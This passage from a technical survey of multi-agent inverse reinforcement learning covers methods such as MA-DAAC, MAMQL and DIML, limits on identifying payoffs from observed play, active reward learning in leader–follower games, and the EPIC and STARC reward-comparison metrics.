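MA-AIRL trains a separate network for each agent to estimate the value of all the agents' joint actions. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five possible actions, three agents have 125 joint actions and sixteen have about 150 billion.

Jeon and colleagues replaced these networks with a shared one that uses *attention*, a mechanism that learns which other agents matter for each agent's current decision. Their method, MA-DAAC, also reuses old simulation records, so it needs fewer new ones. They tested it with 8, 12 and 16 agents, half of them mobile rovers and half stationary towers. Each tower saw a destination and had to guide its rover there by sending messages.

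With 16 agents, MA-DAAC's improvement over MA-GAIL was about six times as large as MA-AIRL's when there were 50 demonstrations, and a little over twice as large when there were 200. With 8 agents and 200 demonstrations, MA-DAAC imitated the experts no better than MA-GAIL, so its advantage was mainly in the harder cases. New policies trained on the rewards MA-DAAC recovered did better than those trained on the other methods' rewards, but performance fell as the number of agents rose.

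Discriminators that saw only one agent's observations and actions learned much faster in these large groups than ones that saw everyone's. But in some tasks a discriminator has to see the actions. In the small task where one agent told another where to go, the speaker's observation stayed the same throughout an episode, so a discriminator that saw only this observation couldn't distinguish a correct message from a wrong one.

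When there are thousands of agents, mean-field methods track the share of the population in each state instead of each individual agent. A commuter, for example, responds to how crowded a station is rather than to each passenger. The size of the problem no longer depends on the number of agents, but the approximation requires them to be interchangeable, at least within a few types. It is a poor fit for towers and rovers, or for a merge where one particular driver matters.

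### Inverse Q-learning for several agents

Adversarial training is slow and can be unstable because the rewards and policies keep changing in response to each other. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, remove the discriminators. Their method, MAMQL, learns one value function per agent, averaged over what the other agents might do:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

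Each agent chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of $\bar Q_i$, as in a quantal response equilibrium, so the method needs no separate policy network. The value function also implies an immediate reward, equal to $\bar Q_i$ minus the discounted value of the next state. Training raises this implied reward on the demonstrated steps and lowers the value of the states that the current policies reach.

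Like the method of Fu and colleagues, MAMQL gives each agent a single-agent problem based on the others' policies, but it updates those policies together as it learns instead of estimating them once at the start. It also fits a reward $R_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ that depends on every agent's actions. The demonstrations constrain only the average of this reward over the other agents' usual behaviour, so its values for unusual behaviour depend partly on the neural network and its training.

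Haynam and colleagues used three simulated environments. In Gems, two agents could each collect gems of their own colour, or cooperate to collect purple ones worth six times as much. In Overcooked, two cooks had to make and deliver soup together. The third was a crossroads where four cars had to reach their destinations without colliding. The table gives average returns, which are per agent for Gems.

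| | Gems | Overcooked | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Single-agent inverse Q-learning, extended to joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Imitation | 4.45 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL's agents collected as much reward as the experts at the crossroads but only about half as much in Overcooked. In Gems, the extended single-agent method's agents went only for purple gems, while MAMQL's also picked up their own gems on the way. MAMQL needed 4,000 to 13,000 training episodes, while MA-AIRL needed 100,000 in every environment. The squared error of MAMQL's recovered rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'.

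### Agents who are still learning

Equilibrium is a doubtful assumption when the agents are new to the game. Drivers facing a new toll may take weeks to settle into a routine, and most of the methods above would treat their early choices as noise. An and Du's method, DIML, uses those choices to infer a shared rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, such as a toll scheme or a platform's bonus system.

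DIML assumes that each agent keeps a score for every action and updates it after every round:

$$Q_i(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t)+\alpha\,u_i(\cdot,a_{-i}(t)).$$

Here $u_i(\cdot,a_{-i}(t))$ lists what agent $i$ would have received for each possible action, given what the others did, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The agent chooses actions with higher scores more often. For any candidate payoff rule, the analyst can compute these scores and check how well they predict the next action. The method represents the payoff rule as a neural network and adjusts it to make the observed sequence of choices as likely as possible.

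Suppose both of a driver's scores at the merge start at zero, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. She yields and the other driver goes. If the reward for a collision is −10, her score for going falls to −5 and her score for yielding to −0.5, so the probability that she goes next time is 1%. If the reward for a collision is only −2, the probability is 38%. Her reaction is therefore evidence about the reward for a collision, even if no collision happens.

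The inference depends on knowing how people learn. The model above assumes that the driver can work out what she would have received for the action she didn't take. If she learns only from her own experience, the analyst will misread her reaction. An and Du tested the method on simulated learners, in settings that included congestion tolls, subsidies for public goods and games with a hundred participants. They report that it recovered the payoff differences that behaviour can reveal.

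### Tests on people

The strongest evidence from human behaviour comes from choices much simpler than driving. Waugh and colleagues used 30,000 observations of students in a laboratory game, in which groups of four decided at the same time whether to enter a market that paid less when more people entered. In a Nash equilibrium, people would have entered half the time on average, but this described the students poorly. With expected payoff as the only feature, the regret method predicted their choices better than a model equivalent to single-agent maximum-entropy IRL. Recent history predicted much of the behaviour that had looked strategic, so the gap narrowed when both models also used it, and the single-agent model then did better when data were scarce.

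They also studied when six hotel chains opened or closed hotels in 40 Texas counties over fifteen years. Compared with counting past outcomes, single-agent IRL reduced the prediction error by 4.3%, and the regret method reduced it by 6.3%. The methods were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the improvement came from predicting which one would. Interaction should matter most for that prediction, since a chain's decision depends on which chains are already there. But the improvement is small, and the model assumed all six chains had the same preferences.

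Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023), in *Dec-AIRL*, filmed pairs of people sorting onions at a table, inferred one reward for the team, and used the resulting policy to control a robot working beside a person. Their method accounts for each worker seeing only part of the situation. For example, a robot can't tell whether its partner has already judged an onion to be blemished. The method reproduced the demonstrated behaviour more accurately than MA-AIRL, and the robot was better at avoiding clashes such as both workers reaching for the same onion. A shared reward is reasonable here because the two workers, unlike two drivers at a merge, have the same goal.

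The four-car crossroads is a much weaker test of how people interact. Its expert drivers were trained agents with a known reward for arriving and a known penalty for colliding, and their choices were close to those MAMQL assumes. Haynam and colleagues warn that people may have biases this model of choice cannot represent, and that driving systems would need significant testing before use on real roads. A human driver may also misjudge the other car's speed or wrongly expect it to stop, and a method that assumes equilibrium would attribute both mistakes to the driver's preferences.

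## What observed play reveals about payoffs, and how to learn more

Records of a game usually show each agent facing only one pattern of behaviour from the others. To predict what an agent will do when the others change, an analyst needs her payoffs against other patterns, and the records may contain no information about those. This ambiguity is in addition to the one from potential shaping, and it arises even in a game with a single decision, where there is no future reward to trade against present reward.

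### A stag hunt with several explanations

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In one version, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

An analyst who only ever sees both hunters hunt stag, and assumes they are playing a Nash equilibrium, learns that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other keeps hunting stag. That is one payoff comparison per hunter. Freihaut and Ramponi give two other games in which the same comparisons hold. The table shows one hunter's payoffs, which are the same for both hunters.

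| | Original game | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| She hunts hare, partner hunts stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| She hunts stag, partner hunts hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Equilibria without random choice | Both stag, or both hare | Both stag | Both stag, or one of each |

A hunter in the original game should switch to hunting hare if her partner does, but in either alternative game she should keep hunting stag. The analyst's records fit all three games perfectly, so the analyst cannot use them to determine which prediction is right.

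The feasible reward set for a Markov game has the same gap in every state. Suppose the agents never randomise, and take any joint action $a$ in which everyone except agent $i$ does what the records show. Agent $i$'s reward must then have the form

$$r_i(s,a)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')-A_i(s,a),$$

where $V_i$ is any function of the state and $A_i$ is what agent $i$ loses by departing from her own observed action. This loss cannot be negative, and it is zero if she does not depart. The terms in $V_i$ are the familiar freedom of potential shaping. For joint actions in which anyone else departs from the records, $r_i$ can be anything. (The formula that Freihaut and Ramponi print sets $A_i$ to zero for those joint actions instead, which would rule out their own examples.)

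The unconstrained part of the reward function grows quickly with the number of agents. When four cars meet at a crossroads and each driver has three possible actions, the other three drivers' actions can combine in 27 ways for any one driver. If those three always act the same way in a given state, the records constrain that driver's reward in that state for only one of the 27 combinations.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider a narrower set, containing only the reward functions that preserve every equilibrium of the original game. This set would exclude both alternatives in the table. But the analyst has seen only one equilibrium, and finding one is computationally intractable in general Markov games even when the payoffs are known.

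### What random choices add

Agents who sometimes take the worse action reveal more, because the frequencies show how much worse it is. Suppose the hunters play a quantal response equilibrium of the original game, with a temperature of 2 for the first hunter and 1 for the second. The first then hunts stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Let $g$ be the advantage of stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and $h$ the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare. The two hunters' choices give

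$$0.89g-0.11h=2\log\frac{0.78}{0.22}\approx2.53,\qquad 0.78g-0.22h=\log\frac{0.89}{0.11}\approx2.09.$$

The solution is $g\approx3$ and $h\approx1$, the correct values, and it rules out both alternatives in the table. The four payoffs themselves remain unknown, because only these differences affect the hunters' choices.

This works because the analyst knows both temperatures and knows that the hunters have the same payoffs. If their payoffs could differ, the analyst would have four unknown payoff differences and still only two equations. If their temperatures were equal, they would hunt stag equally often and the second equation would repeat the first.

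Freihaut and Ramponi also argue that entropy regularisation, which produces this kind of random choice, leaves a game with a single equilibrium, but this is true only if the choices are random enough. With a temperature of 0.2 for both hunters, the original game has three quantal response equilibria, in which they hunt stag about 0.8%, 17% and almost 100% of the time. In the last, each hunter hunts hare about once in three million days, so the records would look just like those of hunters who never do.

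A more general limitation is that an agent's choices depend on her payoffs only through their average over what the others do. For two players with policies $\mu$ and $\nu$, the formula that recovers a reward from a soft-optimal policy becomes

$$\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b)=\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s').$$

The left-hand side is one average for each of the first player's actions, while the reward has a separate value for each combination of her action and the other player's. The rank tests for demonstrators who do not interact can therefore identify only this average.

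The problem goes away if we assume that the reward is a sum of two parts, one for each player's action. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the part that depends on a player's own action is then identifiable up to a constant. But the assumption also removes most of the strategy, because it implies that the immediate advantage of one action over another never depends on what the other player does. This excludes the stag hunt, where hunting stag is better by 3 if the other player hunts stag and worse by 1 if the other player hunts hare.

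### A follower's response to a new policy

Different payoffs can have the same average, as a leader–follower game shows. The leader chooses between two actions with equal probability. A follower who knows these odds picks $b_1$ over $b_2$ 73% of the time. With a temperature of 1, this means $b_1$ is better for the follower by 1 on average. Its advantage could be 1 against both of the leader's actions, 2 against one and 0 against the other, or 5 and −3. The table shows how often the follower would pick $b_1$ in each case if the leader changed the odds.

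| Advantage of $b_1$ against the leader's two actions | 50/50 | 90/10 | 10/90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 and 0 | 73.1% | 85.8% | 55.0% |
| 5 and −3 | 73.1% | 98.5% | 10.0% |

More observations at 50/50 make the estimate of the average more precise but don't help distinguish the rows. A few dozen observations at 10/90 would distinguish the last row from the others.

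### Estimating every payoff table that fits

Given this ambiguity, an analyst might report the whole set of feasible payoff tables and leave choosing one for later. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) ask how many observations estimating that set takes when two players repeat the same one-shot game and the analyst sees only their actions.

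If the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium, there may be no sufficient number of observations. Suppose a hunter and her partner both always hunt stag. Her payoff for stag is then at least as high as for hare, and it may be much higher. If she instead hunts hare one day in a thousand, the two payoffs must be equal, because she would never choose the worse one. A tiny difference in behaviour therefore changes the feasible set drastically. An analyst needs about 3,000 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand action, and about three million for a one-in-a-million action. If actions may be arbitrarily rare, no fixed amount of data is enough.

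The problem becomes solvable if the analyst knows that the players take every action they ever use with probability at least $\pi_{\min}$. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of observations she needs is then

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions per player, $\epsilon$ is the allowed distance between the estimated set and the true one, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The first term covers the time it takes to see every action that the players use, and the second covers the time it takes to estimate the frequencies.

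Another way out is to assume that each player may fall short of her best possible payoff by up to $\alpha$ on average. With $\alpha=0.01$, a hunter who hunts hare one day in a thousand could lose up to 10 each time she does it. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, this limit has no effect, so "never" and "almost never" lead to nearly the same feasible set. For small $\epsilon$, the number of observations needed is proportional to

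$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\alpha}.$$

Halving the allowance $\alpha$ therefore doubles the data required. The hard cases are actions with frequency near $\alpha/2$, where a small change in frequency determines whether the limit has any effect. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on either rate in the worst case, and a simple method achieves both. It counts how often each player takes each action, then returns every payoff table for which those frequencies are an exact or approximate equilibrium.

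Better estimates of the feasible set let the analyst check whether a prediction holds for every payoff table that fits the observed play, but they do not make the set smaller. A table of zeros, for example, always belongs to it. In the stag hunt, no prediction about how a hunter would respond to a hare-hunting partner holds for every table in the set.

### A rank condition for zero-sum games

Zero-sum games are easier because both players' choices depend on the same payoff table $Q$. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, assume a quantal response equilibrium with a known temperature. Let the first player have $m$ actions and policy $\mu$, and the second $n$ actions and policy $\nu$. Comparing each action with action 1 gives

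$$\sum_b\nu(b)\,\big[Q(a,b)-Q(1,b)\big]=\lambda\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)},$$

$$\sum_a\mu(a)\,\big[Q(a,b)-Q(a,1)\big]=-\lambda\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}.$$

There are $m-1$ equations of the first kind and $n-1$ of the second. A game with six actions per player has 36 payoffs but only ten equations, so the analyst needs a further assumption. Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Substituting this into the equations gives a linear system in the weights, and the behaviour determines the weights if and only if the system's matrix has rank $d$. The rank can be $d$ only if $d\le m+n-2$, and it may be lower even then.

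Their simulations include a case where the condition fails. With six actions per player and six features, there were more equations than unknowns, but some combinations of the weights still had no effect on behaviour. As the number of observations rose from a thousand to a million, the equilibrium computed from the estimated payoffs converged to the true equilibrium, even though the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true payoffs. An analyst who judged the method only by how well it reproduced the players' behaviour would have missed the error in the payoffs.

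In a Markov game, the condition has to hold at the current step and at every later one. The players' choices at one step reveal the long-run value of their actions, and the analyst has to subtract the value of the next state to get the immediate reward. Any ambiguity about later steps therefore carries over to earlier ones. In a simulated game with six steps and four states, increasing the observations from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the error in the equilibrium by 66% and the error in the reward by 41%. Doubling the data from 50,000 to 100,000 reduced the reward error by only 8%, while the theoretical rate implies 29%.

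### Changing the dynamics and changing the rivals

Most games are not zero-sum, and an analyst may not know the right features. The analyst can instead observe the same agent in more than one situation. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study a firm that repeatedly decides whether to be active in a market while its rivals do the same. They show that changes in the dynamics and changes in the rivals' behaviour remove different ambiguities about payoffs, so more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

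If the rivals change their behaviour but the dynamics stay the same, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains. When the firm's payoffs may depend on its rivals' actions in any way, only a second set of dynamics can remove this ambiguity.

If the dynamics change but the rivals' behaviour does not, a different ambiguity remains. The firm's payoff may include a bonus that depends on the state and the rivals' actions but not on the firm's own action. This bonus cannot affect which action is better now, so it matters only if it makes some states more attractive than others. If its average over the rivals' actions is the same in every state, it has no effect on the firm's behaviour under any dynamics.

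Counting these hidden bonuses gives the number of rival policies that an analyst needs. Let $M$ be the number of states and $K$ the number of values needed to describe how a payoff depends on the rivals' actions. A bonus then has $MK$ free values. For each rival policy in the data, a hidden bonus has to have the same average in all $M$ states, which is $M-1$ equations. One bonus always stays hidden, the one that is the same everywhere. To rule out the rest, the number of rival policies must be at least

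$$\left\lceil\frac{MK-1}{M-1}\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Liu and Lin prove that this many policies can be enough when the analyst also has two sets of dynamics.

$K$ depends on what the analyst assumes. Suppose there are 12 states and five rivals, each either active or inactive. If only the number of active rivals matters, and each one has the same effect, then $K=2$ and the analyst needs three rival policies. If each rival has its own separate effect, $K=6$ and she needs seven. If any combination of rivals can have its own effect, $K=32$ and she needs 35. Either of the simpler assumptions can also let her use just one set of dynamics, because potential shaping usually produces payoffs that violate the assumption, but she may then need more rival policies.

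Liu and Lin check the count in a game with two states, where the firm and its single rival each have two actions. The firm has eight unknown payoffs, and the formula gives three rival policies. Under one set of dynamics, three policies give a rank of 6. Adding a second set of dynamics raises the rank to 7, which identifies the payoffs up to a constant. With only two rival policies, the rank could not exceed 6 under any number of sets of dynamics.

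Even full rank for one firm is not enough for the analyst to predict what will happen after the market changes. The firm's payoffs determine its best response to any given behaviour by its rivals. To predict how all the firms will behave, the analyst also needs the rivals' payoffs and, if there are several equilibria, a way of choosing between them.

### Rivals who barely change

Under the rank condition, rival policies of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three different policies, although they carry almost no information. Suppose a firm enters a market about half the time, and a rival's presence lowers the firm's gain from entering by 1. If the rival's probability of being present rises from 0.500 to 0.502, the firm's expected gain falls by 0.002 and its probability of entering falls by 0.05 percentage points. An analyst would need about eight million observations of each situation to detect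 this change at two standard errors, but only about 200 if the rival's probability rose from 0.3 to 0.7.

Effects that depend on several rivals at once are even harder to measure. The model assumes that rivals act independently once the state is known, so an effect that requires two rivals to be active together shows up only when both change their behaviour. If each changes its probability by 0.1, the signal is on the order of $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. Let $\eta$ measure how far the rivals' policies are from a common baseline, and let $D$ be the largest number of rivals that jointly affect a payoff. Liu and Lin prove that the smallest relevant singular value is at most a constant times $\eta^{D}$, so the data needed grow at least in proportion to $1/\eta^{2D}$. With a tenth of the variation, the analyst needs about a hundred times as much data to measure the effect of one rival, and ten thousand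 times as much for the joint effect of two. Adding more dynamics cannot improve this rate.

In simulations with one rival, the analyst's estimates of payoffs that depended on the rival were half as precise as estimates of other payoffs when the rival's policies varied by up to 30 percentage points from the baseline, and 25 times less precise when they varied by up to 2.5 points.

Standard confidence intervals can also be too narrow, because they leave out the error in the estimated dynamics and rival policies. In a simulation with two rivals and 8,000 markets, nominal 95% intervals for payoffs that depended on the rivals contained the true value only 75–78% of the time. Liu and Lin use a method that includes this error, and its joint confidence set contained the true payoffs in 95% of runs.

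### American Airlines and Southwest

To see how much information real data contain, Liu and Lin used records of flights between large US cities from 2016 to 2019. They treated American Airlines as the firm and Southwest as its rival, and counted an airline as active on a route in a given quarter if it made at least twelve departures. The data covered 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, and Southwest was active in 95.4% of them.

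Each state combined the level of demand with whether each airline had been active in the previous quarter, which gave 12 states and 48 unknown payoffs for American. Liu and Lin divided the records into six groups by period and distance and treated each group as a separate environment. The rank was 42, five short of the 47 needed to identify the payoffs up to a constant.

The payoffs that counted as identified were still very uncertain. American's observed behaviour spanned 8.9 units on the log-odds scale, the gap between a probability of about 1.2% and one of 98.8%. The confidence interval for the best-measured payoff difference that depended on Southwest was 52.7 units wide. By Liu and Lin's rough calculation, narrowing it to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much independent data. A model in which American ignored Southwest completely also passed their statistical test. This is weak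 evidence that American did ignore Southwest, because the test was unlikely to reject that model even if it were false.

Even these figures are probably too favourable. Liu and Lin tried five ways of dividing up the states and the records. In three of them, Southwest's behaviour differed between groups by no more than chance would produce. The method also requires American's payoffs to be the same in every group, but they may not have been, because the groups differed in fuel prices and kinds of route. Liu and Lin present the exercise as a check on the data and do not estimate how Southwest affects American's profits.

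### Choosing policies that reveal the follower's reward

An analyst who takes part in the game can create the variation that records of past play lack. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who repeatedly commits to a policy and observes how a follower responds. Their motivating examples are rangers who plan patrols against poachers and defenders who protect computer networks from attackers.

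The leader doesn't need the follower's exact reward. She needs an estimate that leads her to a good policy. Let $J(\mu)$ be the leader's expected reward when she commits to policy $\mu$ and the follower responds to it. The *Stackelberg sub-optimality* of $\mu$ is

$$\max_{\mu'}J(\mu')-J(\mu),$$

the amount she loses compared with the best policy she could have committed to. Regret, by contrast, holds the follower's behaviour fixed, so it ignores how the follower would react to a different policy.

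Suppose the leader in the earlier example earns 1 whenever the follower picks $b_2$. If the advantage of $b_1$ is 2 against her first action and 0 against her second, she should always take her second action, and the follower will pick $b_2$ half the time. If the advantages are 0 and 2, she should always take her first. Observations of the follower's choices while she mixes her actions 50/50 fit both cases equally well. If she guesses wrong, the follower picks $b_2$ only 12% of the time, and she earns 0.38 less per round than she would with the right action. If she stays at 50/50, the follower picks $b_2$ 27% of the time, and she earns 0.23 less in either case.

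Bergerault and colleagues prove a general version of this. In some games, if the leader collects data with any fixed policy, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a certain positive level with probability greater than one half, even with unlimited observations. In the example, the leader can avoid the problem by trying each of her actions separately.

Their algorithm chooses what to try next. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that the follower is soft-optimal with a known temperature. It begins with a warm-up, in which the leader takes her individual actions in proportions calculated to cover all the features. It then repeats the following steps:

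1. Estimate the follower's reward weights by maximum likelihood from all the responses so far.
2. For each possible leader policy, calculate how much the next response would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights, if the current estimate were correct.
3. Commit to the most informative policy and record the follower's response.

At the end, the leader adopts the policy that is best for the estimated reward.

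Step 2 uses the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible responses change with the weights. A response that the leader can already predict adds little. Suppose she has many observations at 50/50 and estimates the advantage of $b_1$ as 2 against her first action and 0 against her second. She then expects $b_1$ 88% of the time against the first and half the time against the second, so trying her second action gives her more than twice as much information about how the two advantages differ.

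After $K$ rounds of these steps, the leader's loss is, with high probability, at most on the order of $d/\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of her rewards. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that in some games no algorithm can do better than the order of $\sqrt{d/K}$, even if it adapts its policies as it learns. Their bound therefore shrinks as fast as possible with the number of rounds, though it may grow faster than necessary with the number of features.

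The count $K$ does not include the warm-up, which can be very long. Its length is proportional to $e^{2S/\lambda}$, among other factors, where $S$ is a limit on the size of the reward weights and $\lambda$ is the follower's temperature. This factor is about 7 when $S/\lambda=1$ and about 22,000 when $S/\lambda=5$. A follower who almost never picks a worse option reveals little about how much worse it is. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

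Bergerault and colleagues tested the active method on a simulated wildlife reserve, where a ranger chooses patrols and a poacher responds. They compared it with choosing a new random patrol in every round, keeping one random patrol throughout, and several methods that learned from an equilibrium between ranger and poacher. The equilibrium methods had an advantage, because someone must already know the equilibrium to supply their data. Over 50 runs, the active method did about as well as the best alternative or better. The researchers also gave the ranger new objectives after 1,600 observed poacher actions, to see whether the learned reward was still useful for planning different patrols.

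The simulated poachers followed exactly the choice rule the algorithm assumes, and each round was a single decision. Extending the method to games where actions affect later states is still an open problem. The guarantee also covers only the leader's final policy. A ranger who leaves part of a reserve unguarded to see whether poachers go there may lose animals while she learns.

### Followers who notice the probing

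The method assumes that in every round the follower knows the leader's current policy and considers only that round when responding. Real followers may not know the policy, or may also consider how their response will affect later rounds.

A poacher may take weeks to realise that the patrols have changed. Suppose the true advantage of $b_1$ is 2 against the leader's first action and 0 against her second, and she switches from 50/50 to always taking her second action. A follower who has not noticed still picks $b_1$ 73% of the time. The leader would infer an advantage of 1 against her second action and, because the average under 50/50 was also 1, the same against her first. She would wrongly conclude that her policy makes no difference to the follower. She can reduce this error by announcing each policy, which makes learning more conspicuous, or by waiting for behaviour to settle, which makes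 it slower.

A follower who realises that the leader is learning has a reason to mislead her. Suppose the advantages are the same 2 and 0, $b_2$ always gives the follower nothing, and the leader still wants $b_2$. If she learns the truth, she will always take her second action and the follower will earn nothing. The follower can instead behave as though the advantages were 0 and 2. When the leader tries her first action, it then picks $b_1$ half the time instead of 88% of the time and loses 0.76 on average. It loses nothing when she tries her second. Over 100 rounds of probing, split evenly between the two actions, the follower loses about 38. The leader then settles on her first action, and the follower can go back to picking $b_1$ 88% of the time, which earns it 1.76 per round and makes up the loss in 22 rounds.

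The leader could not detect this deception from the probing data, because the false behaviour fits the model perfectly. More probing rounds would make her more confident in the wrong reward. But she can catch the deception later if she keeps comparing the follower's responses with her predictions. She expects $b_1$ half the time, so a rate of 88% would stand out within about ten rounds. To avoid detection, the follower would have to keep up the pretence. In this example it would still earn 1 per round, while the leader would get $b_2$ half the time, as much as she could have had by knowing the truth.

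## Testing a recovered reward

Researchers test recovered rewards in five main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. They predict actions left out of the fitting, recover a reward planted in simulated data, compare the result with a known reward, train a new agent on the recovered reward, and predict behaviour after the environment or the other agents change. The order is rough because a reward can pass a strong test and fail a weaker one.

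### Held-out actions and planted rewards

Predicting held-out actions shows that a model describes behaviour in familiar situations, but a policy estimated by counting can do this without a reward function. Better predictions don't guarantee a better reward either. When Shah and colleagues learned a planner without an anchor, it predicted actions well, but the inferred reward was almost useless.

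To test the reward itself, researchers simulate a demonstrator whose reward they have chosen and check whether the method recovers it. Gleave and Habryka, for example, generated their demonstrations with the same soft-optimal model that their algorithm assumed. Such a test catches programming errors and shows how many demonstrations the method needs. Success shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it is weak evidence that the method will work on human behaviour. A harder test gives the simulated demonstrator a bias that the method does not allow for.

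A known reward can also come from outside a simulation. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) suggest training a stand-in for the true reward on a large set of human data, then using it to judge methods that had less data. With a suitable distance measure, the errors at most add up, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the truth and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the truth.

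### A perfect correlation and a disastrous reward

The correlation between a recovered reward and the true reward depends on which states are compared. Suppose the true rewards of four states are 0, 1, 2 and −10, and the demonstrator never visits the last one. A model that extrapolates the trend learns the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. Over the states in the demonstrations, the correlation is 1. But a new agent that can reach all four states and is trained on the learned reward will go to the last one and stay there, which is the worst thing it could do under the true reward.

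Including the fourth state with a weight of only 1%, and the other three with 33% each, lowers the correlation to 0.39. Weighting all four states equally lowers it to −0.67. A test set should therefore include states that a new agent might reach, even if the demonstrator avoids them.

Correlation can also make a good reward look bad, because a large potential-shaping term is harmless but can bring the correlation close to zero. Ordinary correlations, like those reported for MA-AIRL, are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers first remove such differences.

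### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to do this. It first converts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and $A$ is a random action. If someone adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, the extra terms in the formula cancel, so the standard form stays the same. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms and converts it into a distance between 0 and 1:

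$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

EPIC therefore ignores potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number and added constants. It does not use the dynamics, so a single number covers every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

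where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward and $K$ grows when the comparison leaves out transitions that the optimal policies use. With $\gamma=0.95$, the factor $16/(1-\gamma)$ is already 320, so the distance has to be very small before the guarantee is useful.

The size of the reward is also a poor guide to how much an error matters when the agent can't control much of that reward. Suppose a commuter gets 10 on rainy days, which are half of all days, and an extra 0.1 for taking the train. A learned reward gives the correct value for rain but −0.1 for the train. With a discount factor of 0.9, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is about 0.01, yet an agent that maximizes the learned reward makes the wrong choice every day.

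### STARC

*STARC* metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) deal with this case. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that take the dynamics into account. One version starts from a fixed policy $\pi$, such as choosing at random, and computes

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of following $\pi$. This is how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. The method then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between the two. In the rain example, the weather drops out because no action affects it. The two rewards then point in exactly opposite directions, and the distance takes its largest value, which is 2 with the usual Euclidean measure.

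STARC metrics ignore potential shaping, positive scaling, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes. The distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also bound the most true reward that someone could lose by switching to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, this worst-case loss is at least one constant times the distance and at most another. EPIC satisfies neither bound for this measure of loss.

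STARC depends on the dynamics, so the analyst should compute it using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be applied. In the earlier two-state example, the distance between rewards A and B is 0 under the original dynamics. When actions fail 20% of the time, the distance is 1, because only the agent with reward A remains indifferent.

### How well the distances predict the loss

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They measured how closely each distance tracked the loss from optimising one reward when the other was the true one. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the version of STARC described above. A different measure of size and distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.87. The choice of measures matters more for EPIC, whose correlation fell to 0.05 with one combination.

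Estimates in large environments are less reliable. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its reverse was 1.71. The estimates ranked five rewards in a sensible order, but an analyst could not have used them to tell whether any one reward was good enough.

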